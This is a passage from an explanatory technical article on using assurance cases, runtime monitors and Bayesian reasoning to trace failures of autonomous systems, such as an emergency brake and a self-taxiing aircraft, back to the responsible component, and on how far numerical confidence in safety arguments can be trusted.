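# Tracing failures of autonomous systems to the responsible component: assurance cases and the attribution problem

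## Assurance cases, components and the attribution question

An autonomous system is a machine that can make decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone or an insulin pump that sets its own dose. It consists of components, which are parts with their own inputs, outputs and task, such as a sensor, a program, a trained model or sometimes a human operator. When such a system injures someone, engineers want to know which component to repair, and courts and insurers want to know whose component it was. Attribution means identifying the component whose behaviour caused a particular failure. An assurance case may help with this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some required property, and engineers call it a safety case when that property is safety. They write the safety case before the system goes into use and must state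 why they trusted each part and what they assumed, so an investigator may be able to use it to trace an accident back to its source.

Suppose a car's automatic emergency brake has four components. A camera films the road, a perception model trained on example images marks any pedestrians, a planner works out whether the car is about to hit one, and an actuator applies the brakes. If the car does not slow down for a pedestrian, a witness at the roadside cannot tell which component was responsible. The camera may have delivered a blurred image, or the perception model may have missed a person in a sharp one. The planner may have received the right position and computed the wrong path, or the actuator may have failed to carry out a correct command.

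### A small assurance case for the brake

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes an assurance case as a claim about the system, evidence about its design, development and tested behaviour, and a structured argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is a hierarchy of steps. Each step supports one claim with evidence, smaller claims, or both, and further steps support the smaller claims.

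*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of almost exactly this kind of brake. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. Its top requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out both missed pedestrians and ghost braking, where the car brakes because the model has mistaken a traffic cone or an animal for a person. Under the numerical requirements, the model may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and within 80 metres it must locate each one to within 50 centimetres.

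SMIRK also has a radar, which the four-part brake above does without. With SMIRK's figures for the perception model and invented entries for the rest, a small case for the four-part brake could look like this:

| Component | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Delivers ten usable images a second | Bench tests, service records | The lens is clean and the sun is not low ahead |
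| Perception model | Misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m; places the others to within 50 cm | Results on images that engineers kept out of training | Pedestrians on the road resemble those in the test images |
| Planner | Commands full braking when it receives a pedestrian on a collision course | Code review, simulated crossings | The positions it receives are correct to within 50 cm |
| Actuator | Reaches full braking force within a fixed time of the command | Track tests | Tyres and road give normal grip |

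The top claim, that the car brakes for pedestrians in its path, depends on all four rows. The planner's assumption is also part of the perception model's claim, which helps an investigator trace a failure. If the log shows that the planner did nothing because it received a position that was off by two metres, the planner behaved as its row specifies and the investigator can move one row up. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 research workshop, calls this the assumption/guarantee style of specification, in which a component guarantees some properties provided that others hold.

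The claims column gives an investigator the standard against which to compare the car's recorded behaviour. The evidence column shows the conditions in which the component was tested, and so whether they included dusk on a country road. The assumptions are often the most useful entries, because they are easy to check against the scene. If mud covered the lens, the camera's claim no longer applied, and the investigator turns to whoever was responsible for keeping the lens clean. Borg and colleagues make a similar assumption about the driver. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, which makes the driver another component of the system, with a task that the safety case relies on.

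Extensive documentation supports the table. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learned components that requires 34 items. These include logs of how engineers generated the training data, developed the model and tested it, and a log of erroneous behaviour found during integration. Some assurance cases also list defeaters, stated reasons why a claim might be false. None of this material records what happened on the evening of the accident. That information has to come from a recorder in the car. Without one, the investigator has a standard but no record of the car's behaviour to compare with it.

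How much the case helps also depends on how its claims are broken down. Rushby notes that a claim can be divided by component, but also by property, environment or configuration. A case arguing that the brake is safe in daylight, at night and in rain might be convincing yet contain no separate claim about the planner. The steps in an assurance case are also mostly what Rushby calls inductive, meaning that they give strong reasons for a claim but leave some doubt. No assurance case is therefore a proof, and an accident does not show that somebody argued dishonestly or badly.

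### Faults and failures

A specification is a checkable statement of what a component must do under stated conditions. A fault is a component's departure from its specification. A failure is harmful or unacceptable behaviour of the whole system. Faults and failures can each occur without the other.

Suppose the perception model places a pedestrian 90 centimetres to the left of where they are standing. The specification allows an error of at most 50 centimetres, so this is a fault. The planner still finds the pedestrian in the car's path, the car stops, and nobody is hurt.

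Now suppose the model fails to detect the pedestrian at all, and that this miss is within the 7% that the specification allows. The camera delivers good images. The planner receives no pedestrian detection, so it doesn't command braking, and the actuator receives no command. The car hits the pedestrian even though every row of the table holds.

Aviation has examples of this second pattern. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems that software implemented. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) devote a stage of their method to this problem. They warn that a design that implements every identified safety requirement may still be capable of doing something else that is hazardous. One of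 their examples is a passenger shuttle that may drive too close to the footpath because its cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight. The car industry has a separate standard for each situation. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 with hazards from a function that works as intended but is not good enough.

The 7% allowance is a rate, so a single miss cannot show that the model exceeded it. To establish a fault, an investigator would have to run the model on many images like the one it missed. A model exactly at the limit would miss about 7 in 100. If misses were independent, it would miss 20 or more in fewer than one in ten thousand tests of 100 images, so 20 misses would be good evidence of a fault. But the result depends on which images count as similar. They could be any images taken at dusk, or only images of people in dark coats, at dusk, on a bend. The model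 may look worse with a narrower comparison, and the 7% figure does not settle which comparison is right.

### Components that learn

The perception model is a learning-enabled component, meaning that engineers trained it on data rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They train a model because nobody can write a definition of a pedestrian that covers every posture, coat and lighting condition. Instead, they specify error rates on a collection of images, so the specification is only as complete as that collection.

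Farrell and colleagues mention people carrying umbrellas as a group that training data may underrepresent. If 5% of pedestrians carry umbrellas and the model misses all of them but finds everyone else, its overall miss rate is 5%, which is within the limit. But it would be close to useless on a wet evening, when most pedestrians might carry umbrellas. Another of their examples is a system that identifies a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. If the car brakes hard and the car behind runs into it, it is unclear whether the detector was at fault, because there was a human figure where it found one. Specifications tend not to settle whether a picture of a person counts as a pedestrian until a case like this occurs.

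Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this problem the "semantic gap", meaning that the normal conditions for a complete specification of the intended function are absent. The gap is serious for attribution because a fault is a departure from a specification. Where the specification does not cover a component's behaviour, there is no definite answer to whether the component was faulty, however good the logs are.

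SMIRK contains what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, a filter that is meant to reject input unlike anything in the training data, so that strange objects do not trigger the brakes. The filter may also make failures harder to attribute, because it could in principle reject a real pedestrian who looks unusual. The neural network would then have detected the person, but the recognition component, which contains both the network and the filter, would still have missed them. Which component was responsible would depend on how finely one divides the system. Borg and colleagues also report that making the training images in a simulator particularly limited the validity of the negative examples, the images that contain no pedestrian. A low false-alarm rate on such images is therefore weak evidence about real roads.

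Uncertainty about whether a model is wrong has two sources. One is randomness in the world, such as sensor noise or the way a coat happens to fold, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Testing can measure how often the resulting errors occur, but more testing will not eliminate them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the component. If nobody has tested the model on pedestrians with umbrellas, nobody knows its miss rate for them, and a week of tests would greatly reduce that uncertainty. Farrell and colleagues point out that performance figures typically come only from the data engineers used to develop and test the model, which may not represent the world in which it will operate.

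SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second, so five images cover at most half a second of driving. If misses were independent, each with a probability of 7%, the probability of five in a row would be 0.07 to the fifth power, or less than two in a million. Repeated images would then make the brake very reliable. But if the model misses a pedestrian because of the umbrella, it will probably miss the pedestrian in the next images too. Borg and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind, since they set a separate requirement that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the model may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

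The kind of uncertainty behind a collision matters to an investigator. A miss within a measured random error rate traces back to the person who accepted that rate, whereas a miss in untested conditions traces back to the person who decided that the testing was sufficient. To tell them apart, the investigator needs an assurance record (the case together with its test results, doubts, monitoring data and logs) in which engineers noted each component's uncertainty and where the figure came from. With good enough records, investigators can calculate which components to suspect.

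### Four questions inside "who is to blame?"

After the collision people will ask who is to blame. That runs together four questions, and different evidence answers each of them.

Finding which component deviated means comparing logs with specifications. Hawkins and colleagues use a table to find hazards in advance, and it also works well for tracing a failure back to its source. For each decision, the table lists the real state of the world, the system's "belief state" (its internal representation of that world) and the action it selects. Their example is a robot with an object in its path. If the robot drove on and its representation contained no object, the trouble lies in sensing or perception, but if the representation did contain the object, the place to look is the decision-making. The collision is the same in both cases, so the investigator needs a record of the internal representation,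 which video of the crash will not supply.

The usual first test of whether a component's deviation mattered is the but-for test, which asks whether the failure would have happened without it. Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres a second) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian was in view from 80 metres away and the perception model missed them throughout, the miss was a but-for cause of the collision, because the car would otherwise have stopped in time. If the pedestrian stepped out from behind a hedge 15 metres ahead, the car would still have hit them at about 46 km/h even with immediate full braking. The miss was then not a but-for cause of the collision, but it may well have been a but-for cause of the pedestrian's death. The investigator therefore has to specify which harm is being explained, and a simulator that can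 replay the event with the miss corrected is more useful here than argument.

The but-for test has known weaknesses. It counts too many things as causes, since the collision would not have happened if the pedestrian had stayed at home. It can also miss causes. Suppose the perception model missed the pedestrian and the actuator had also jammed. Correcting either fault alone would not have made the car brake, so the test wrongly excludes both. Some formal definitions of causation handle such cases better. For most purposes, an investigator is looking for a culpable component, meaning one that breached its specification or duty and whose breach made a difference to the failure.

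**Who was responsible for the component?** A supplier may have trained the perception model, the carmaker may have set the 7% limit, and an assessor may have accepted both. The record can mislead investigators about who was responsible, because requirements change during development. Hawkins and colleagues describe how designers respond when a bought-in component, such as a sensor, cannot fully meet its original requirements. They change the system around it, perhaps by adding another component, and then redefine what the bought-in part has to do. An investigator who holds the supplier to the original requirement will blame the wrong company.

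A human operator can also be given a task that no human could perform. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver who takes over from a self-driving car may need around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering. If a safety case relies on the driver to rescue the car within five seconds, almost any driver would fail to meet that requirement. Burton and colleagues use the term "responsibility gap" for situations that lack the normal conditions for holding a human being morally responsible for harm. Regulation, meanwhile, increasingly requires safety engineers to produce evidence that they used AI responsibly, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues observe in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*.

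**Who pays?** Law and insurance determine this, and the answer can differ from the answers to the other three questions. A manufacturer may have to compensate a victim for a defect in a part that another company made. It may also be unclear whether anyone has to pay, because the victim cannot prove what the law requires. Burton and colleagues call this the liability gap, where the normal conditions for securing compensation are missing. Making someone pay regardless of fault, for instance, can close this gap without identifying which component failed.

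### Traceability in current guidance

To answer any of these questions, an investigator needs traceability, the ability to follow a recorded connection from one item to another. The most detailed current guidance is SACE, which the University of York first issued in 2022 and revised as version 1.1 in July 2026. Hawkins and colleagues provide traceability by dividing a system into tiers and linking each tier's safety requirements to those of the tier above. For a self-driving car, the highest tier is the whole vehicle. The next tier contains sensing, control and actuation, and the one below contains components such as the camera and the perception and planning software. Perception is further divided into localisation, detection and prediction. Designers start with safety requirements for the whole vehicle, such as "keep enough distance from the car in front", and derive narrower ones for each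 lower tier. Every derived requirement must preserve the intent of the one above it, and designers must maintain the links when the design changes.

SACE calls for an explanation of why the lower requirements are sufficient to capture the higher one, not just a link between them. An investigator will want this explanation most. In the case of the brake, the most important sentence in the record may be the one explaining why a 7% miss rate was compatible with stopping for pedestrians. SACE also calls for a development log of key design decisions and a verification log of what testers did, when, and who did it, along with the problems they met and how they fixed them. Those entries bear directly on who was responsible for a component.

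But the trail covers only the period before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues exclude safety management during operation from the scope of SACE, along with legal and ethical questions and the special problems of several autonomous systems working together. Their links also run from requirements down to components to show that a design is safe, whereas attribution starts from an event and has to run the other way.

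Farrell and colleagues explicitly ask for that reverse direction. On accountability, they write that it must be possible to trace whatever a system does or decides back to the part or process where it began, and they want engineers to plan for this during design rather than after deployment. They have investigations and tort claims (civil suits for damages) in mind. They recommend, among other things, logging a system's decisions while it runs and feeding the logs back into the assurance case. They conclude that it remains difficult to keep requirements, assurance arguments and actual behaviour aligned between design and operation, particularly for systems that evolve. In the brake example, if the carmaker retrains the perception model after the car has gone on sale, the test results in the original safety case describe a component that is no longer in the car.

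## From component uncertainty to suspects in a self-taxiing aircraft

To calculate which component to suspect, an investigator needs to know how likely each one was to be faulty and how likely each fault was to lead to the accident. Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai showed where such figures can come from in their research on an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along the painted centreline of a runway. The camera is mounted on the wing, points towards the nose and films the runway. A neural network of about 100 layers uses each image to estimate the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance between the nose wheel and the centreline. A conventional controller uses that estimate to steer the aircraft back to the line. If the aircraft ran off the side of the runway, the camera, the network, the controller and the steering would all be possible causes.

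### An error estimate for each image

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023), first presented in 2019, deals only with the network. The three treat it as a sensor and estimate how wrong its output is likely to be for a particular image. An average error over all images would not show this, because the network may do well at noon and badly in fog. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known examples and gives each prediction a standard deviation. The known examples here are simulator images for which the aircraft's true position, and therefore the network's error, is recorded.

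The method assumes that the network makes similar errors on similar images. The arithmetic is simple when there is only one known example. Suppose the network's estimate was wrong by e on that image, its errors in general have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between its errors on the known image and on a new one is r. Then:

predicted error = r × e

standard deviation of the prediction = s × √(1 − r²)

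If the error on the known image is 0.5 metres and the general standard deviation is 1 metre, the predicted error on a very similar new image (r = 0.9) is 0.45 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.44 metres. If the two images have little in common (r = 0.1), the predicted error is 0.05 metres and the standard deviation is still almost 1 metre, so the known image barely reduces the uncertainty. With many known images X, their errors E and a new image X′, the prediction becomes K(X′, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ E, where K is a table of how strongly the errors on each pair of images vary together.

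Asaadi and colleagues trained the network on images from clear days at noon. They ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons, fitted the Gaussian process to 600 of them and tested it on the rest. About 68% of the network's actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. If the errors were normally distributed, about 68% and 95% would have done so, which means errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as the method implied (9% against 5%). During one taxi run, the uncertainty was very wide for roughly the first 350 images, and some errors still fell outside the two-deviation band. Asaadi and colleagues concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted there, and suspected that their 600 examples included too few from similar conditions. The uncertainty was noticeably higher on images from foggy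 noons and from 6 p.m., and they suggest using such a rise as a warning that the network is working in unfamiliar conditions.

An investigator could use a log of these figures to check whether the network was in familiar conditions in the seconds before an accident. The log alone would not show that the network was faulty, because Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement for it and could only report how its errors were distributed. With a requirement, the same distribution would give the probability of a fault. If the estimate had to be correct to within 1 metre, that probability would be about 10% for the very similar image above.

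### From the estimate to the runway edge

An accurate network does not guarantee that the aircraft stays near the line, since something else may steer it away. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) therefore moved their analysis from the network to the whole aircraft. They calculated an assurance measure, the probability that the aircraft's true cross-track error is less than 2 metres. The measure is based on performance objectives that professional pilots supplied.

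The calculation uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has arrows from the variables that directly affect it and a table of its probabilities for each combination of their values. This one is dynamic, meaning it repeats the same variables for successive moments. The aircraft's true position depends on its true position a moment earlier, because the aircraft has inertia, and on the neural network's earlier estimates of position and heading, because the controller acted on them. The current image adds information about where the aircraft is, and a separate detector reports whether the image is so unusual that it should be given little weight. Asaadi and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with 280 decision trees at this stage because it needed too much computing for images.

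In one test scenario the assurance measure was about 95%. The model can also forecast about two seconds ahead, a span based on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit. The claim of safe taxiing counted as false once the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%. Engineers picked that threshold by judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often. The aircraft's software turned the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

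Asaadi and colleagues compared the Bayesian network with the neural network's own estimates in conditions new to both. A neural network trained on afternoon images and tested in the morning recognised between 85% and 95% of the positions that were outside the limit, while the Bayesian network classified every position correctly. A version of the neural network trained only in clear weather recognised just 1% of the positions outside the limit under an overcast sky at 12:15. The Bayesian network recognised 99% of them, but it also classed a fifth of the acceptable positions as violations. The tests covered only taxiing at constant speed in a flight simulator, and Asaadi and colleagues describe themselves as cautiously optimistic.

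The 12:15 result is useful for attribution. If a log showed a high probability that the aircraft was outside the limit while the neural network was estimating a position well inside it, an investigator would have reason to check perception first. But the model has no variable for whether the controller or the steering is working, so the investigator can't use it to calculate the probability that either has failed. The effects of both are included in the probabilities that link one moment's position to the next, so a jammed nose wheel would show up only as an unlikely movement.

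### Risk estimates that change during operation

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, came closer to a model with a separate place for each protection. ReSonAte estimates the risk of an accident while a system is running. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which sets out how a threat may lead to a loss of control and then to harm, and which barriers could stop it on the way. Their main example is a simulated car. The threats are a pedestrian crossing and a slow or stopped vehicle ahead. A learned driving program is the barrier against each of them, and a radar-based emergency brake is the last barrier before a collision. The calculation is:

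collision rate = (pedestrian rate × P(program fails) + vehicle rate × P(program fails)) × P(brake fails)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the car meets one pedestrian and one slow vehicle a minute, the program avoids a collision with 90% of each, and the brake prevents 80% of the remaining collisions. The collision rate is (0.1 + 0.1) × 0.2, or 0.04 a minute. If something blocks a camera and the program's success rate falls to 60%, the collision rate rises to 0.16 a minute. ReSonAte makes this kind of adjustment continuously. Monitors check each of the car's three cameras for blur and blockage, another monitor checks for unfamiliar images, and ReSonAte lowers its estimate of the brake's success rate as rain gets heavier.

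To measure the effect of each condition, Hartsell and colleagues ran simulations in which only one threat could occur and counted how often the barrier failed. They used 300 scenes for the slow-vehicle barrier alone. They then compared ReSonAte's estimates with the results of 608 simulated drives, which were deliberately difficult and averaged 0.829 collisions a minute. ReSonAte's changing rate fitted the results better than a constant rate of 0.829 (a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7), even though that constant was the average of the same drives. ReSonAte's estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs raised the processing time from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, which is a long time in an emergency.

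ReSonAte's equation assumes that the barriers fail independently once the conditions are known. It also takes the list of current faults as an input. Hartsell and colleagues leave isolating those faults to a separate diagnosis program. They did not need one for the car because its monitors were enough to identify each camera fault. ReSonAte therefore estimates how much a blocked camera raises the risk, but a person or another program has to establish that the camera is blocked.

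Engineers can also take the structure of such a model from the hazard analysis they already have to do. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a self-parking car. They started from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and drew a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the events that could cause it. Each event became a variable in a Bayesian network. Where several causes must coincide, the network multiplies their probabilities, and where any one is enough, it calculates the probability that at least one occurs. Experts supply the first probability tables, and simulation data can refine them. While the car is moving, the network takes in the weather, the road and the speed, and gives a current level of confidence in the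 training data, the model and the tests. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a driving simulator but gave no figures for the accuracy of its confidence values.

The probabilities also need to be updated with data from service. Denney and Pai (2024) returned to the taxiing aircraft to address this in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. One of the aircraft's barriers switches off the camera-based perception when that perception goes wrong. In their invented figures, the barrier worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The operators then relax it to get more aircraft through the runway, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations, which lowers the overall success rate to 30 in 42, or about 71%. In the data, worn or hidden runway markings also appear more common than assumed. Together these changes raise the probability of leaving the runway by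 49%, although the risk stays in the same official category and no accident has occurred. Denney and Pai call this gradual change practical drift.

An investigator should be careful with the 71%, because it combines 32 tests of the barrier as designed with 10 operations after it was relaxed. If relaxing the barrier affected its performance, the success rate on the day of an accident may have been closer to the 60% seen in the recent operations. Ten operations are too few to tell whether it did, and Denney and Pai note that their software so far calculates only with single values, without the uncertainty around them.

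### Reasoning from the failure back to a component

All of these calculations work from the parts towards the risk of the whole, and attribution has to run them backwards. Both directions can use the same probabilities, and Bayes' rule connects them. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the relation for a system with a learned perception unit:

P(Failure | Faulty) × P(Faulty) = P(Faulty | Failure) × P(Failure)

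The vertical bar means "given". "Faulty" refers to the perception unit and "Failure" to the whole system. Each side of the equation is the probability that both happen. P(Failure | Faulty) is how often a perception fault leads to a failure, which engineers can estimate in a simulator. The investigator wants P(Faulty | Failure), the probability that perception was faulty given that the system has failed.

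Rueß and Burton use the relation in the forward direction, to estimate how safe the system is. To keep the example short, they assume that every other component is perfect and that a perception fault is the only possible cause of a failure. P(Faulty | Failure) is then 1, and the failure probability equals the left-hand side. This simplification is fair in a sketch of how to calculate risk, but in an investigation it would assume the answer, because investigators would attribute every failure to perception before looking at the logs. The assumption also rules out failures without any fault, such as a miss within the emergency brake's 7% allowance.

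Without that assumption, the investigator has to add up all the ways the failure could have happened. In a hypothetical example, a taxiing aircraft has a perception model, a planner that turns the model's estimates into steering commands, and an actuator that turns the nose wheel. The aircraft has run off the runway, and exactly one of the three components was faulty. The figures below are invented, and the fault probabilities are for a single taxi run.

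| Faulty component | Probability of the fault | Probability that the fault causes this failure | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 63% |
| Planner | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 31% |
| Actuator | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.000009 | 6% |

The shares are the posterior probabilities, which take the failure into account, and the probabilities from before the failure are the priors. Actuator faults are the most dangerous, but they are so rare that the actuator's share is only 6%. Perception faults usually do no harm, but they are common enough to make perception the leading suspect. If the investigator had assumed, as in Rueß and Burton's example, that only perception could be at fault, perception's share would have been 100% and the estimated failure probability would have been 0.0001 instead of 0.000159, the sum of the three products.

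Then the investigator recovers the log of a monitor that checks the perception model. The monitor read normal throughout. It reads normal in 20% of perception faults and in 95% of cases where the fault lies elsewhere. Multiplying each product by the matching figure and dividing by the new total gives 26% for perception, 62% for the planner and 11% for the actuator, so the planner replaces perception as the main suspect.

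But that result depends heavily on the investigator's prior. If perception's prior had been 0.01, its posterior would be 78% even after the normal reading. The higher prior need not mean that the model is any worse. Laplace's rule of succession, which Hartsell and colleagues use to estimate their barriers, puts the probability of a fault at (k + 1) / (n + 2) after k faults in n tests. A perception model with no faults in 1,000 test runs gets a probability of about 0.001, while the same model with no faults in 100 runs gets about 0.01. The increase from 26% to 78% therefore comes entirely from running 900 fewer tests.

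A poorly assured component is therefore only a suspect. Its high posterior is a good reason to examine it first, and perhaps to ask why it went into service with so little testing, but it is weak evidence about what the component did on the day of the failure. An insurer who paid out according to these shares would also give suppliers a reason to understate their doubts, since a supplier who honestly recorded 0.01 would look three times as suspicious as a rival who recorded 0.001.

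More direct evidence reduces the influence of the priors. Suppose that instead of the monitor's reading, the investigator has a log of the position estimates, checks them against the tyre marks and finds them accurate. If the estimates would pass this check in only 1% of perception faults that lead to this failure, and always when the fault lies elsewhere, perception's posterior is about 2% with the low prior and 14% with the high one. Two investigators who disagreed by a factor of ten about perception's reliability would now both look mainly at the planner. Tests that separate the suspects are therefore more useful than better priors, and an investigator would still want to replay the run with the planner's behaviour corrected before naming it as the cause.

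### Bad estimates, shared faults and missing causes

If every fault probability in the table were ten times too low, the shares would not change, because they depend only on the components' relative probabilities. The shares become less reliable when the estimates for one component are worse than those for the rest, which is most likely for a learned component. The Gaussian process for the taxiing aircraft was close to correct on average in familiar conditions, but much less reliable in the first 350 images of one run. Accidents are more likely in unfamiliar conditions, so the average fault probability in an assurance case may be least accurate when an accident happens. Probabilities that depend on the weather and the state of the cameras, as in ReSonAte, are better priors than a single average, provided the simulations covered the conditions of the accident.

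Very small probabilities are hard to check. By Laplace's rule, it would take about 100,000 test runs without a fault to support the actuator's figure of 0.00001, so such a figure is likely to rest on experience with similar parts and on engineering judgement. Denney and Pai accept that concerns about the credibility of numbers for rare events are legitimate, and suggest that comparing risks, as they do with their 49% increase, partly avoids the problem. Comparison may also help in attribution, because an investigator needs only the relative sizes of the probabilities. But as the example showed, a tenfold error in one component's figure alone is enough to change the leading suspect.

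The calculation also assumed that only one component was faulty. That would be safe if faults were independent, because perception and planner would both be faulty in only one run in ten million. But suppose they share a power supply, and half of the planner's faults occur when a drop in voltage upsets both. Each component has the same overall fault probability as before. If a double fault causes the failure 95% of the time, then before the monitor's log is taken into account, the chance that both were faulty is about 27%, and the chance that the planner alone was faulty is only 14%. An assurance case that lists a fault probability for each component, but not what the components share, would not show this. The power supply, which was not in the table, might be the part that needs repair.

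A monitor can share weaknesses with the component it monitors. The Gaussian process uses features that the neural network extracts from the image, and Asaadi and colleagues point out that it may be less reliable if the network produces similar features for very different scenes. The position estimate would then be wrong and the uncertainty low, for the same reason. The 20% in the example is an average over all perception faults. Among the faults serious enough to put the aircraft on the grass, the monitor might read normal 60% of the time, because the same images cause errors in both the network and the monitor. A normal reading would then leave perception at 52% and the planner at 41%, making perception the leading suspect instead of the planner.

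Causes that nobody listed are harder to deal with, because the shares of the listed causes add up to 100% even when a cause is missing from the table. Denney and Pai's diagram for the aircraft includes centreline markings that are worn or hidden, which is not a fault in any of the three components. Suppose this problem has a probability of 0.0005 on a given run and leads to the failure 20% of the time, and that the monitor reads normal in 95% of those cases. Adding it to the table gives it a 56% share after the monitor's reading and lowers the planner's share from 62% to 28%.

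An investigator can partly check the table by comparing its total with the fleet's record. The three products add up to about one such failure in 6,300 runs. If the fleet has had five in that many runs, either the probabilities are wrong or a cause is missing from the list. The investigator can also add a row for "something else". Its figures will be guesses, but they show how large an unlisted cause would have to be to overturn the ranking.

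### Can anyone calculate confidence in an argument?

The aircraft studies take their probabilities mainly from simulations. But much of an assurance case consists of claims such as "the list of hazards is complete", which have no error rate to measure. Researchers have long tried to calculate confidence in these claims as well. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such proposals for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories of evidence that distinguish ignorance from disbelief, and one used weighted averages. Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli wrote one of the Bayesian proposals.

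Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each proposal's own example, then changed the inputs and checked whether the result still made sense. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. In one, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that its list of hazards was complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the method gave 89.460% confidence in safety. Raising the 85% to 99.9% gave 89.996%, and lowering it to 0.01% gave 86.404%, so near-certainty that the list was incomplete made almost no difference to the result. In other cases, many well-supported claims hid one that had hardly any support. Of the remaining three proposals, two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

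They also found little evidence for the methods. Most proposals came with a single example that gave a plausible answer. One had an experiment with 31 master's students, but its designers set up and tested the method on the same data. Another had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, which shows the experts' expectations rather than the method's performance. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Rueß and Burton cite the same problem and see no justification for relying on such calculations in safety engineering without strong evidence that they are trustworthy.

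One reply is to measure the system instead of the argument, as Asaadi and colleagues do. They criticise earlier work, including Denney and Pai's own, for following the structure of the argument and relying on subjective data that is hard to validate. Their assurance measure can be checked in a simulator, where the aircraft's true position is known, but it covers only properties for which such a check exists.

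Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, answer the counterexamples. In their method, Assurance 2.0, assessors first look for reasons why each claim might be false and check that the argument is logically sound. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes. A claim with almost no support would fail these checks, so many strong claims could not hide it. For the hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in the rest of the argument, 90%, by the confidence that the list is complete. The result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%, which is much closer to what one would expect.

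Bloomfield and Rushby's reply to another objection is less convincing. Graydon and Holloway noticed that some methods give different results depending on how the author divides up the argument. The average of two claims with 95% and 50% confidence is 72.5%, but if the author splits the stronger claim into ten, each with 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this contrived, and argue that if someone divided a test campaign into ten parts, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true, but assessors have to make the reduction themselves, and nothing in the formula ensures that they do.

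Bloomfield and Rushby also used to recommend multiplying the confidence in all the claims that support a conclusion. They no longer do so in general, because in a large argument the result is always very low and hardly depends on what the argument is. They still accept Bayesian networks, but only if people build them for the case at hand. They say that the 2011 method by Denney, Pai and Habli, which derives its network automatically from the argument, misses the dependencies between claims, which are the main reason to use such a network. The power supply shared by perception and planner creates such a dependency, which an argument divided neatly by component would leave out.

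Practitioners have so far been hard to persuade. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied Assurance 2.0 to safety cases for the most advanced AI models, reports scepticism about the existing numerical methods and cites structured interviews with 19 practitioners. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids the known counterexamples, but the validation Graydon and Holloway asked for would take controlled experiments or historical studies.

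The same standard should apply to calculations used to identify suspect components. The three-component example passes the simplest version of Graydon and Holloway's test, since a component with a fault probability of zero gets a share of zero, and a monitor that reads normal equally often in every case leaves the shares unchanged. Passing this test is little evidence that the shares are right. Hartsell and colleagues compared their forward estimates with 608 simulated drives. To check the backward calculation, engineers could plant known faults in a simulator, let the system fail many times and count how often components with a share of about 62% were the cause. If that proportion was far from 62%, the figure should not go into an accident report.

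## Tracing the Guam and Nimrod accidents through safety arguments

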